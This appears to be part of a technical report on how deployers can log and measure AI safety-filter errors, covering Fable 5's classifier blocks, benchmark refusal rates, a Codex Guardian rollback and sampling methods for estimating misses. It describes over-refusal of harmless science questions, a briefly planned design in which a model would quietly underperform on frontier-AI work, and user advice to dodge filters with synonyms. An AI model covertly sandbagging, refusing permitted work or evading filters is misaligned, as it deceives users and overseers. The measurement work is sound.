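Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter rates the severity of content in each harm category, and Microsoft suggests experimenting with different thresholds when the filter makes mistakes. A deployer that saves the severity ratings can do much of this using past requests. If it blocked everything rated "medium" or higher last month, it can count how many of those blocks a "high" threshold would have avoided, and have reviewers check whether those blocks were mistakes. In 2025, Google's Gemini API used similar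 labels, from "negligible" to "high", to rate the probability of harm in each category.

None of these settings controls the filters that a model's developer imposes. A deployer that runs Claude through Bedrock has two filters, its own guardrail and Anthropic's classifiers. If it puts the guardrail in detect mode, Anthropic's classifiers will still block requests, and the guardrail's trace won't show why. The deployer therefore has to record which filter blocked each request, as well as the category.

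### The hidden limits of June 2026

A log of these fields is only as complete as the vendor's reporting, and for a short time in June 2026 Anthropic planned not to report one kind of intervention. According to the system card released with Fable 5 on June 9, the model would identify requests aimed at developing frontier (the most advanced) language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, described a "huge outcry".

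Anthropic backed down on June 10, the day after the launch. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week, and that the API would return a reason. Anthropic apologized and called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff". It had hidden the safeguard partly because people can probe a visible one. Anthropic kept the limits because its terms forbid customers from using its models to build competing ones. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the limits completely.

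If a deployer had logged every field during those days, the log entry for a request affected by the hidden limits would presumably have shown Fable 5 as both the requested model and the one that answered, with a normal ending and no category. An answer without any limits would have left the same entries, so the deployer could not have used the fields to count the affected requests.

Saved answers would have helped a little more. The deployer could have checked whether Fable 5 did worse on machine learning tasks than on other programming tasks, but the machine learning tasks may simply be harder. A fair test would need the same model without the limits, which ordinary deployers did not have. Even with that model, a deployer would need about 390 tasks on each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 60% to 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. The test would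 also show only whether Fable 5 did worse on average, not which answers the limits had made worse.

A deployer could also have resent its saved requests after Anthropic made the limits visible, to see which ones now fell back. This would probably have overstated how many requests the old filter caught, since the new one may well catch more. Anthropic explained that it could target hidden safeguards more narrowly because visible ones have to withstand probing.

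Flagged requests of this kind now appear under `frontier_llm`, and deployers can count and review them like any others. Anthropic has promised that users will see a fallback "every time it happens", but deployers can't verify that from their own logs.

### A minimal log for deployers

Eight fields are enough for most of the measurements in this report:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request ID | The vendor's ID for each attempt, plus the deployer's own ID for the original request |
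| Model asked for | The exact name in the request |
| Model that answered | The name in the final response, or "none" |
| Stage | Before any output, partway through, carried over from an earlier fallback, or account-level |
| Category | The filter's name and its original label, including null |
| Time | When the request left and when the first text arrived |
| Application version | The release, with its system prompt, tools and filter settings |
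| Protected copy of the content | Everything the filter could read, and any answer |

The deployer should record the first seven fields for every request, including those that passed. A false positive rate can't be calculated from a log of blocked requests alone, because the log leaves out the harmless requests that passed. Full copies of requests take up much more space and create a privacy risk, so it makes sense to keep them only for all blocked requests and a random sample of those that passed. Reviewers need copies of both kinds so they can label requests without knowing what the filter decided.

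Recording the application version is useful because the deployer's own changes can cause blocks. Anthropic warns that a prompt asking the model to fill in a "reasoning" field can trigger `reasoning_extraction`, and that the wording may be in a system prompt or a tool description. A developer could add such a field to make debugging easier and cause blocks for every customer at once. Without the version in the log, this would look as though Anthropic had made its filter stricter.

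Ready-made logging software can record some of this information. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can send the deployer an event for every refusal, with the request ID, the attempt number, the part of the program that made the request and whether a fallback model has already retried it. By default, the event leaves out the category, and the tool's logs leave out the text of prompts. A deployer can turn on full copies of requests, but the tool cuts each one off at about 60 kilobytes unless the deployer saves them as separate files. Long coding sessions easily exceed that limit, so the shortened copies lack text that reviewers need.

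According to Anthropic's documentation, the same event accepts only four categories and treats any other value as no category. A refusal under `general_harms`, a fifth category, would then look like a refusal with no category. Deployers can avoid this kind of problem by storing the vendor's original response and categorizing it later.

The saved content needs strong protection, since blocked requests from a hospital software firm may contain patients' records, and those from a security consultancy may describe unfixed holes in its clients' systems. It should be encrypted, accessible only to the reviewers, and deleted on a fixed date. The other fields are less sensitive and can stay in the log longer, although user identifiers still need care. Customers can also use the request ID to report a suspected wrong block without handing over the content. OpenAI asks for the ID, the time, the model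 and a short redacted description, and tells customers to leave out passwords and proprietary data.

### How counts go wrong

The most common mistake is probably to confuse per-session rates with per-request rates. Suppose a deployer has 1,000 sessions of 50 requests each, and the filter blocks one request in each of 40 sessions. The filter has interrupted 4% of sessions but blocked only 0.08% of requests. Comparing Anthropic's per-session launch figure for Fable 5 with a deployer's per-request rate requires knowing how many requests the sessions contain.

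Fallbacks that carry over to later turns cause more confusion. Imagine a 20-turn conversation, all within an hour, in which Fable 5's filter blocks the fifth turn. Opus 4.8 answers it, and Anthropic's service sends the remaining 15 turns straight to Opus 4.8. The deployer could report any of these figures:

| What it counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Sessions with a block | 1 of 1 (100%) |
| Answers from the weaker model | 16 of 20 (80%) |
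| Blocks among the requests that Fable 5's filter judged | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Blocks among all requests | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The deployer should calculate the filter's error rate from the five requests that the filter judged. The 80% figure is the one that matters to the customer, who asked for Fable 5 and mostly got something else. Dividing the single block by all 20 turns is wrong for both purposes, because it counts the 15 turns that the filter never judged as if the filter had passed them.

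Retries can inflate the number of refusals. If the filter blocks 10 of 1,000 requests, the deployer's software might automatically resend each blocked request three times to the same model, which Anthropic warns usually produces the same refusal. If every retry is refused, the log will contain 40 refusals in 1,030 attempts, or 3.9%, although the filter blocked 1% of the original requests. Fallback models can have a similar effect, because Claude Code can record two refusals for a single turn if the second model also refuses. Grouping attempts by the deployer's own request ID solves both problems.

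Anthropic suggests counting refusals and answers from fallback models, and raising an alarm when the two counts diverge, since a gap may mean that some refused requests never got an answer. This is sensible, but the deployer should leave carried-over turns out of the comparison. The 20-turn conversation had one refusal and 16 fallback answers, so the total counts could match even if 15 refusals elsewhere were never retried.

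One instruction to an AI agent can lead to several blocks. A coding agent, for example, may divide a job among several subagents, each of which sends its own requests. If the filter stops three of five subagents, the deployer should record three blocked requests and one affected job. The deployer should not mark the whole session as a fallback, because only the blocked subagents move to the weaker model. The fallback setting does not carry over to requests that a tool makes on the agent's behalf. Unless the developer adds the setting there too, blocked tool requests end in plain refusals that the user may never see.

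Blocks can go unnoticed in batches, where a deployer submits many requests together for later processing. Anthropic's service marks a refused item in a batch as "succeeded" because it processed the item without a technical fault, so the deployer has to check each result for the refusal status. Automatic fallback isn't available for batches, so the deployer also has to resend the refused items to a weaker model, often in a new batch. If it gives them new IDs, the second batch will look like ordinary work for that model, and the deployer will lose the record of which requests the filter blocked.

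## Measuring how often harmless requests are blocked

A deployer with a complete log can estimate the false positive rate for its own traffic by reviewing a sample of the blocks its customers encountered. It can also send the filter a fixed set of harmless requests and count how many it blocks. This second method doesn't give the rate for the deployer's own traffic, but it is better for detecting when the vendor has changed the filter.

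### Reviewing a sample of real blocks

Suppose a deployer's log for one month contains 200,000 requests that the filter judged, leaving out turns that went straight to a fallback model. The filter blocked 1,800 of them. The calculation has five steps:

1. Pick 300 of the 1,800 blocks with a random number generator. Taking the most recent 300, or the ones customers complained about, would skew the result.
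2. Have reviewers label the 300 under a written standard. They judge 240 harmless, meaning that the standard allows them, so 240/300 = 80% of the sampled blocks were wrong.
3. Apply that share to all the blocks. 80% of 1,800 is 1,440 wrong blocks.
4. Calculate how far chance could have moved the result. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, is

   (p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

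   where p is 0.8, n is 300 and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It runs from 75.1% to 84.1%, or roughly 1,350 to 1,510 wrong blocks.
5. Divide by the number of allowed requests. The other 360 blocks were correct, which leaves 199,640 requests, and 1,440/199,640 is 0.72%. The interval for the false positive rate is about 0.68% to 0.76%.

Strictly, the deployer should also subtract misses in the last step, because they are forbidden requests too. It doesn't know how many there were, but even 2,000 would only raise the false positive rate from 0.72% to 0.73%.

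Three hundred reviews are plenty to estimate the overall rate. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error, and reviewers' mistakes could easily affect the estimate more, so checking their labels is probably more useful than adding reviews.

However, blocks often come in runs, so the sample is less informative than it looks. *Claude Code keeps blocking you with a "Usage Policy violation"*, an independent troubleshooting page, describes a wave in June 2026 when a single wrong block in Claude Code affected the rest of the session, so that even "hi" was blocked. If the 300 sampled blocks came from 100 sessions, and blocks from the same session always had the same label, the deployer would have only 100 independent observations, and the interval would widen to about 1,280 to 1,560. The simplest remedy is to estimate the error rate from the first block in each session and count the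 later ones separately.

Users also adapt to the filter. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, an article for users of OpenAI's Codex, advises developers to replace words that trigger the filter with synonyms and to keep security work in short, separate sessions. If a deployer's staff do this, or take their security questions to another company's model, the logged rate will fall even though the filter hasn't improved.

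### Breaking the result down

The overall rate doesn't tell the deployer which part of the filter causes the trouble. Suppose the sample of 300 divides like this:

| Category | All blocks | Reviewed | Harmless | Estimated wrong blocks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | 1,200 | 200 | 172 (86%) | 1,032 | 970 to 1,080 |
| `bio` | 450 | 75 | 45 (60%) | 270 | 220 to 320 |
| `reasoning_extraction` | 150 | 25 | 23 (92%) | 138 | 110 to 150 |

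Cybersecurity accounts for most of the wrong blocks, but `reasoning_extraction` may be the easiest to fix, since the deployer's own prompts often cause those blocks. The deployer can get a more precise estimate for a small category by reviewing more blocks from that category. It then has to estimate the number of wrong blocks in each category separately before adding them up, because the combined sample no longer has the same mix of categories as the traffic.

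These figures are counts, not false positive rates. Calculating a rate for `bio` would require the number of harmless biology requests, but the log doesn't record the topic of requests that passed.

The deployer knows how many requests each group of users sent, so it can calculate a rate for each group. Suppose its security staff sent 10,000 requests and everyone else sent 190,000, and the filter blocked 900 from each group. Reviewers check 150 blocked requests from each group and find that 135 of the security staff's and 105 of everyone else's were harmless.

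| Users | Requests | Estimated wrong blocks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security staff | 10,000 | 810 | 8.2% |
| Everyone else | 190,000 | 630 | 0.33% |
| All | 200,000 | 1,440 | 0.72% |

The filter blocks a security engineer's harmless requests about 25 times as often as anyone else's. The deployer might reasonably keep the model for most of its staff and find another for the security team. It wouldn't have known to consider this from the average block rate for harmless requests, which is 0.72%.

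### Sending a fixed set of harmless requests

A deployer that hasn't adopted a model yet has no blocked requests to review, but it can send test requests. In June 2026, an unnamed tester did this with Fable 5, using 120 questions from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions. According to *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the tester took the first 15 test questions in each of eight subjects. Three subjects had no plausible connection with dangerous topics, three were ordinary science and medicine close to those topics, and the filters presumably target the other two.

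The tester ran each question in its own Claude Code process, with the same instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. A script sorted the results into answers and policy errors, so nobody had to judge whether a reply was a refusal. The tester also put the same questions to Opus 4.8 as a control.

| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Blocked on Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
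| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Total | 43 of 120 | 0 of 120 |

Opus 4.8 answered every question, so neither the test script nor an oddity in the questions can explain the blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long muscles take to restore an energy store after hard exercise. It is hard to think of a standard that would forbid either, so the probe is good evidence that Fable 5's biology filter was blocking ordinary schoolwork at the time.

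The exact percentages are much weaker evidence. The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects, and would have been 57% without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics. Chance could also explain why the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, a result the tester emphasized. If the filter were equally likely to block questions in both subjects, a gap this wide would still appear about one time in ten.

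The zero block rates in the three safe subjects are also uncertain, because a filter that wrongly blocked 6% of those questions would still pass all 45 about one time in 16. To show that a rate is below 0.7%, roughly the rate in the example above, a tester would need about 430 questions with none blocked.

The sample was also not random, because the tester took the first 15 questions in each subject. The tester used version 2.1.161 of Claude Code, and the June wave of session-wide blocks began around that version. Those blocks are unlikely to explain the results, because each question ran in isolation and the mathematics questions all passed, but a careful tester would have repeated the probe directly through Anthropic's API.

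As the tester warned, the results also apply only to the filter at the time of the test. Anthropic expected its August retuning to help most with everyday health and educational questions, the kind the probe used, so the figure of 15 out of 15 is probably out of date. Anyone choosing a model today should rerun the test.

### Larger benchmarks and over-refusal test sets

Firms that test AI models ran into the same blocks on much larger sets of questions. On the Artificial Analysis (2026) Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a set of realistic work tasks. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives a rate of 9% for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports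 about 35% for Agents' Last Exam, which consists of long tasks for AI agents.

The same article describes how Vals AI, another testing firm, scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions Fable 5 refused and once with every refusal counted as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The difference is the share of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 answered correctly, so the filter stopped at least 37.6% of the questions.

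| Test set | Content | Share blocked on Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional work tasks | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests combined | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| The 120-question probe | School and college exam questions | 36% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | At least 38% |

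These results support the small probe's main finding, that the blocks were concentrated in science. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* also lists MMLU Pro, a harder version of the probe's question set, among the benchmarks that refusals affected most. But the rates range from 2% to at least 38% for one model in the same month, probably mostly because the questions differed. They also count all blocks, not just mistaken ones, because nobody labeled which blocked tasks were harmless, although an academic exam is unlikely to contain many requests for weapons instructions.

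The evidence on cybersecurity is less consistent. The probe found no blocks on 15 computer security questions, but Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all cybersecurity questions. According to SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, security researcher Matt Suiche found that even a request to "write secure code" triggered the safeguards. Perhaps exam questions about security concepts pass the filter and practical work triggers it. A deployer with a security product should therefore test the filter on tasks from that product.

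Testers reran some of these benchmarks on Fable 5.1 in September. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that 23 of 267 tasks (8.6%) needed a fallback on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. Artificial Analysis reported that fallback models produced about 4% of the output tokens in its index. This can't be compared directly with its June figure of 8%, which was a share of tasks, because one long answer can contain as many tokens as fifty short ones.

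Researchers have also built public test sets for over-refusal, the tendency to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. OR-Bench, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2025, has 80,000 machine-written prompts and a "hard" subset of about 1,000 that leading models tended to refuse. These sets come with labels, allow comparisons between models and include odd phrasings a deployer might not think of.

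Block rates on public test sets are almost no help in predicting how often a filter will block a particular deployer's customers. These sets contain harmless prompts chosen because they look harmful, and a filter could block a third of them and still block only one in a thousand requests to a helpdesk. A vendor can also train its filter on a public set, which raises its score on that set more than it reduces errors for customers.

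Tests that ask one short question at a time also miss blocks that depend on what an agent reads while it works. LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* found that Fable 5.1 still refused harmless biology tasks in September, often well into the analysis. In 40% of these mid-analysis refusals, the model had opened an .h5ad file, a common format for single-cell gene activity data.

A deployer can try to estimate its own block rate by weighting the test result for each topic by that topic's share of its traffic. For example, a tutoring service might get 1% of its requests about school biology, 1% about college medicine and 98% about subjects like mathematics. At the probe's rates, Fable 5's filter would block 1% × 100% + 1% × 53% + 98% × 0%, or about 1.5% of requests. But if the true rate for mathematics were 1%, which the probe can't rule out, the total would be about 2.5%. The service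 would get a better estimate by reviewing its own blocks after a week.

### Detecting a change in the filter

A fixed set of requests is much more useful when the deployer sends it every day. Because the requests stay the same, a change in the results points to a change in the system. About 200 harmless requests are enough to catch a large change. Most should resemble the deployer's real traffic, with customer data removed. A few dozen should be borderline requests that the filter sometimes blocks, since a small change in the threshold will affect those first.

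The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes a free testing tool, Inspect, that can run such a set on Fable 5 with or without fallback. Running a daily test without fallback is safer because Anthropic uses a fingerprint of each conversation's text to recognize those that have already fallen back. An identical request sent again too soon might therefore skip Fable 5 and its filter.

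The deployer then needs an alarm threshold. Suppose the filter blocks an average of 6 of the 200 daily requests, or 3%, during the first month. If each request had an independent 3% chance of being blocked, 14 or more would be blocked by chance on about one day in 320, so an alarm set at 14 would go off falsely about once a year.

That alarm would almost certainly catch a jump to 15% on the first day. If the block rate only doubled to 6%, the alarm would go off on just under a third of days, and the chance of at least one alarm within a week would be above 90%. For smaller changes, the deployer should compare weekly totals.

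The independence assumption makes the threshold cautious, because in a fixed set the filter blocks some requests nearly every time and others almost never. The deployer can also detect changes by looking at individual requests. If five requests that had passed every day for a month are all blocked on the same morning, the filter has probably changed, even though the total is far below 14.

A control model helps rule out other causes. The deployer sends the same 200 requests to an older model from the same vendor, as the tester did with Opus 4.8. If blocks rise on both models, the cause may be the deployer's own software, a restriction on its account or a change that affects all of the vendor's models. If they rise only on the newer model, the cause is more likely to be a change to that model or its filter. The test should use a fixed system prompt and its own account, so that product updates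 and suspicious activity by customers don't affect the results.

The name of the model that answered is also useful here. A different name doesn't appear by chance, so a single unexpected one should set off the alarm. An *Ask HN* post (2026) describes how a Codex user discovered the February rerouting to GPT-5.2 this way, after the tool became slower and felt different.

### The Codex rollback of July 2026

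A surge of wrong blocks in OpenAI's Codex in July 2026 shows how such a test could help. The blocks came from Guardian, or Auto-review, a separate AI agent that decides whether the coding agent may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists what Guardian should stop, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations. Unlike Fable 5's misuse filter, Guardian mainly protects users from mistakes by their own coding agent, but Guardian's wrong blocks interrupt work in the same way.

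According to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*, version 0.144.0 of Codex gave Guardian new instructions on July 9. Guardian then began to treat `git push`, the everyday command for uploading code, as data theft, even when the code was going to the developer's own private repository. OpenAI undid the change in version 0.144.2 on July 13, restoring the previous policy, request format and tool behavior "after rolling back a prompting regression", according to the release note quoted in the article.

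The release note, which is the primary record, shows that a change to Guardian's instructions went wrong and that OpenAI reversed it. It doesn't include the number of wrong blocks or a list of affected commands, so the article is the only source for the `git push` detail.

Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.144.0* (2026) confirms the July 9 date and describes the version as a patch release that moved from the alpha to the stable channel. A developer who read only that summary would have had no reason to expect safety decisions to change.

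A deployer could have caught the problem before its developers did by keeping a list of twenty routine actions, including a `git push` to a private test repository, and running them on the old and new versions before letting anyone upgrade. This works because Guardian's instructions changed with the software version, and its policy is in a public repository where anyone can compare versions. Fable 5's filter runs on Anthropic's servers and can change while the deployer's software stays the same, so a deployer has to test it every day.

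Without such tests, deployers mostly depend on complaints. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards hinder legitimate use* describes how Claude Code users reported a surge of false positives on ordinary software development after Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Complaints can reveal a surge, but they can't measure its size because their number also depends on how many people use the tool and how annoyed they are.

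### The cost of a wrong block when another model answers

If a fallback model answers, the customer may never notice the block, but the deployer can still face fees, delays and worse answers.

The fees depend on the category and on when the filter acts. Under the rules Anthropic published in September 2026, the deployer pays nothing for a `cyber` or `general_harms` block that occurs before any output, but pays the normal request price for a `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction` block. If the filter stops an answer partway through, the deployer pays for the input and the text written so far, whatever the category. The deployer also pays for the fallback answer, although for most models a credit covers storing the conversation in the fallback model's cache.

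A wrong block can save money. In July, Artificial Analysis measured an average cost per Intelligence Index task of $2.75 for Fable 5 with fallback and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. If the block is free and Opus 4.8 then answers, the task might cost about a dollar less than if Fable 5 had answered. If the block comes near the end of a long answer, the task could cost nearly $4.55, the sum of the two averages.

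The customer also waits for the declined attempt before the fallback model starts. Both attempts count against the deployer's rate limits, and if the fallback model has reached its own limit, the customer still gets a refusal. A deployer should therefore reserve enough fallback capacity for days when many requests are declined.

Worse answers are probably the largest harm from blocking harmless requests, and they are hard to measure because nobody sees what the blocked model would have written. The Terminal-Bench results for Fable 5.1 allow a rough estimate. Counting the 23 tasks that fell back to another model as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 tasks out of 267. So 16 of the 23 still succeeded, or 70%, compared with 86% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 handled alone. Some of that gap may be because the blocked tasks were harder. A deployer can make a fairer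 comparison by running both models on unblocked requests that are similar to the blocked ones.

The deployer with 1,440 wrong blocks a month might estimate their cost this way. Suppose each block sends the blocked request and four later turns to the weaker model, which then writes 7,200 answers a month. If tests on similar requests show that staff redo its work 5 percentage points more often than the stronger model's, that is 360 extra corrections. At $10 each, they cost $3,600 a month, or $2.50 per wrong block. Without a fallback, staff would have to handle all 1,440 requests themselves, which would cost $14,400 at the same rate.

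Each block can be much more disruptive for agents. A refusal halfway through a long analysis can lose all the progress so far, so LatchBio recommends setting up a fallback model. When a main agent directs several others, one policy error can stop the whole job.

Frequent interruptions can also make people less careful. A coding agent may have to ask the user for permission before it acts outside its sandbox. OpenAI found in its internal traffic that a sizable minority of users allowed every command starting with "python". A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so these users had given up most of the protection to avoid the questions.

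## Measuring how often harmful requests get through

The deployer with 200,000 requests a month can look for wrong blocks among the 1,800 blocks marked in its log. The misses are among the 198,200 requests that passed, and the log doesn't show which ones they are. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that harm a filter misses appears as passed traffic, so a new kind of attack could succeed all month without changing the number of blocks. Complaints may reveal some wrong blocks but are little help in finding misses, because a customer who has just received help with malware won't report it.

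Misses are also rare, since even 100 would be only about one in 2,000 passed requests, whereas reviewers found that four in five of the blocks they checked were wrong. A month of ordinary traffic may not include any skilled attackers, so it is a poor guide to how well the filter would stop them.

### What a clean sample can rule out

If reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen passed requests and find nothing harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share of all passes is still about 0.3%. If a share p of all passes is harmful, a random sample of n passes will contain no harmful ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit of roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is called the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons,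 some of whom were claiming series of operations without a single death or complication.

For the deployer, the upper limit is 3/1,000, or 0.3%, which is about 595 misses among 198,200 passed requests. The filter correctly blocked about 360 requests, so its false negative rate could be anywhere from 0 to 595/(595 + 360), or 62%. After 33 hours of review, at two minutes per request, the reviewers still can't tell whether the filter catches nearly all harmful requests or only about 38% of them.

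Lawyers have the same problem when they search millions of documents and need to know how many relevant ones they missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, gives an example in which a search finds only 1,000 of 4,000 relevant documents. The other 3,000 are spread among 100,000 documents that the search did not return. A sample of 100 from those documents would contain no relevant ones about one time in 20, and the search would appear to have found everything. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own systems therefore have an incentive to keep their samples small. Reporting the upper limit instead of the zero removes that incentive, because a smaller sample gives a higher limit.

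Conventional sample sizes can also be too small. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" among legal reviewers on samples of 2,399 documents, which estimate the share of relevant documents left behind to within two percentage points. Two percent of the requests the deployer's filter passed is nearly 4,000, 11 times as many as it correctly blocked. Even if a sample of 2,399 passed requests contained no harmful ones, the filter could still have missed about 248, for a false negative rate of 41%.

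### Reviewing the most suspicious passes

Reviewers find more misses if they look where misses are likely. The deployer can run a second screener, another classifier or language model, over the requests that the filter passed to pick out suspicious ones for review. The deployer doesn't need access to the vendor's filter to do this. *CorrectGuard* (2026), for instance, tests models that use only the input and the filter's decision to judge whether the decision was correct. The screener has to read each request before the deployer deletes the content.

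Say the screener picks out 2,000 of the 198,200 passes. Reviewers check a random 400 of them and find 20 harmful, or 5%, which implies about 100 misses among the 2,000. The earlier random sample of 1,000 still provides evidence about the passes the screener didn't pick. It included about 990 of them, all clean.

| Group | Passes | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated misses | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
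| Picked by the screener | 2,000 | 400 | 20 | 100 | 65 to 152 |
| All other passes | 196,200 | 990 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 595 |

This is stratified sampling, in which reviewers sample each group (stratum) at its own rate. Webber gives the general estimator:

estimated misses = the sum, over all groups, of group size × (harmful requests found ÷ requests reviewed).

Pooling the raw finds would be a mistake, as it would be with the categories of blocks. Applying the pooled rate of 20 finds in 1,390 reviews to all passes would give an estimate of about 2,850 misses.

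The 400 extra reviews show that the filter misses some harmful requests. With 100 misses among the passes, a random sample of 1,000 would have found none of them about 60% of the time. The estimated false negative rate is now 100/460, or 22%, and the true rate is unlikely to be below 15%. But the screener has barely lowered the upper limit, because the other 196,200 passes could still contain 595 misses.

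To set an upper limit of 20 misses in that remainder, reviewers would need about 29,400 reviews with no misses, since 3/29,400 of 196,200 is 20. That would take one person roughly 980 hours, or half a year. Finding even one miss would raise the limit to about 32, and if the remainder contained just five misses, a sample of 29,400 would more likely than not include at least one.

AI labelers make samples of this size affordable. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest that labels over a million items a day. As with human reviewers, an AI labeler's false flags can outnumber its correct ones, but they can still be few enough to recheck. A labeler that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests would wrongly flag only about 29 in a sample of 29,400, and an expert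 could recheck those in an hour or two. The rule of three also holds only if reviewers recognize every harmful request in the sample. If the labeler recognizes only 80%, the limit rises from 20 misses to 25.

The deployer should also calculate a single limit for the whole remainder. If it divided the 196,200 passes into five equal groups, reviewed 200 from each and found no misses, each group would have a limit of about 589 misses, and the five limits would add up to 2,943. Pooling the same 1,000 reviews gives a limit of about 589 for the whole remainder. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result even more pessimistic in this way.

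The number of misses the remainder contains depends on the screener. Sandoval and Topcu's method detected between 29% and 81% of the unsafe items that the original filters had passed, depending on the filter and the dataset. The 100 misses that the deployer's screener found would imply a total of about 123 at the highest of these rates and about 345 at the lowest. Their method also needs access to the filter's internal calculations, which only someone who runs the filter has.

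Even a well-designed review can end up with too few harmful examples. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) estimated what share of violations an automated scanner caught in transcripts of AI agents' work. The researchers aimed to review 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark because they expected random sampling to find few violations. They still struggled to reach their target of 100 confirmed violations, and their estimates of the scanner's sensitivity had wide confidence intervals.

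### How the vendor's scores would help

The vendor has a ready-made way to sort the passes, because its filter has already given each one a score. With those scores, or just a label that places each request in a broad band, reviewers could concentrate on requests that came close to being blocked. Here is how 1,000 reviews might turn out:

| Score band | Passes | Reviewed | Harmful | Estimated misses | 95% range |
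|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 1,200 | 300 | 24 | 96 | 65 to 140 |
| Middle | 12,000 | 400 | 2 | 60 | 16 to 217 |
| Low | 185,000 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1,850 |

The estimate is 156 misses, based on 26 harmful requests. A simple random sample would have needed about 33,000 reviews to find 26. The reviewers shouldn't see the bands or the filter's decisions. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) used a similar procedure to check for people who appeared in both the training and test images of face recognition systems. Its reviewers judged possible matches from six score bands without seeing the scores, and the researchers weighted each band's result by its size.

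The low band is the weak point, as the remainder was before. The vendor could solve much of this for all its customers at once by reviewing a sample of low-band requests from its whole traffic. If it reviewed 100,000 and found nothing harmful, the upper limit would be 3 in 100,000, or about six misses among the deployer's 185,000. The deployer would then only need to review the top two bands. This assumes that its low-band requests resemble those of other customers, which may not be true for a security consultancy. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) warns of the same problem with AI judges, whose error rates on one agent's work may not apply to another's.

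Pinterest gives each item its own chance of selection instead of using bands. That chance depends on the item's risk score and how many people saw it. Each violation found counts in inverse proportion to that chance, so a risky item that was likely to be picked counts for less. Dobi and colleagues report that using the risk scores put 6 to 11 times as many violations into the sample for the same number of labels. In a simulation, scores that had become less accurate widened the confidence interval by up to 63% but barely biased the estimate.

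A sample can concentrate too much on the risky items. If one of the 300 low-band requests in the table had been harmful, it would have added 617 misses to the estimate. In the same simulation, the steepest weighting gave an interval 2.9 times as wide as the one from the moderate weighting that Pinterest uses. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, found that combining groups with score-based selection is usually safer than relying on scores alone. On one small medical dataset, selection by score did slightly worse than random sampling, while the combination did better than both. The combination did not do best every time, but on a set of handwritten digits it was about as precise as a random sample nine times larger.

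A more basic limitation is that the scores come from the filter that made the mistakes. They help find requests that the filter nearly blocked, but a harmful request that completely fools the filter gets a low score and ends up among the 185,000. The deployer's own screener could still catch that request, so the vendor's scores would not make the screener redundant.

### Estimating misses that nobody has found

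The deployer can use the filter and the screener together to estimate how many harmful requests both missed. Reviewers judged 60 of the 300 sampled blocks to be correct. The deployer runs those 60 harmful requests through its screener, which flags 30, or half of them. If the screener also catches half of the harmful requests that the filter misses, the 100 it found are half of a total of 200, and the other 100 got past both.

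The general formula is

total = number found by A × number found by B ÷ number found by both.

The filter caught 360 harmful requests. The screener would catch about 180 of those and the 100 that the filter missed, for a total of 280. The estimated total number of harmful requests is therefore 360 × 280 ÷ 180 = 560. By this estimate, the filter missed 200 of them, a false negative rate of 36%. Because the calculation rests on small samples, chance alone could put the number of misses anywhere from about 120 to 330.

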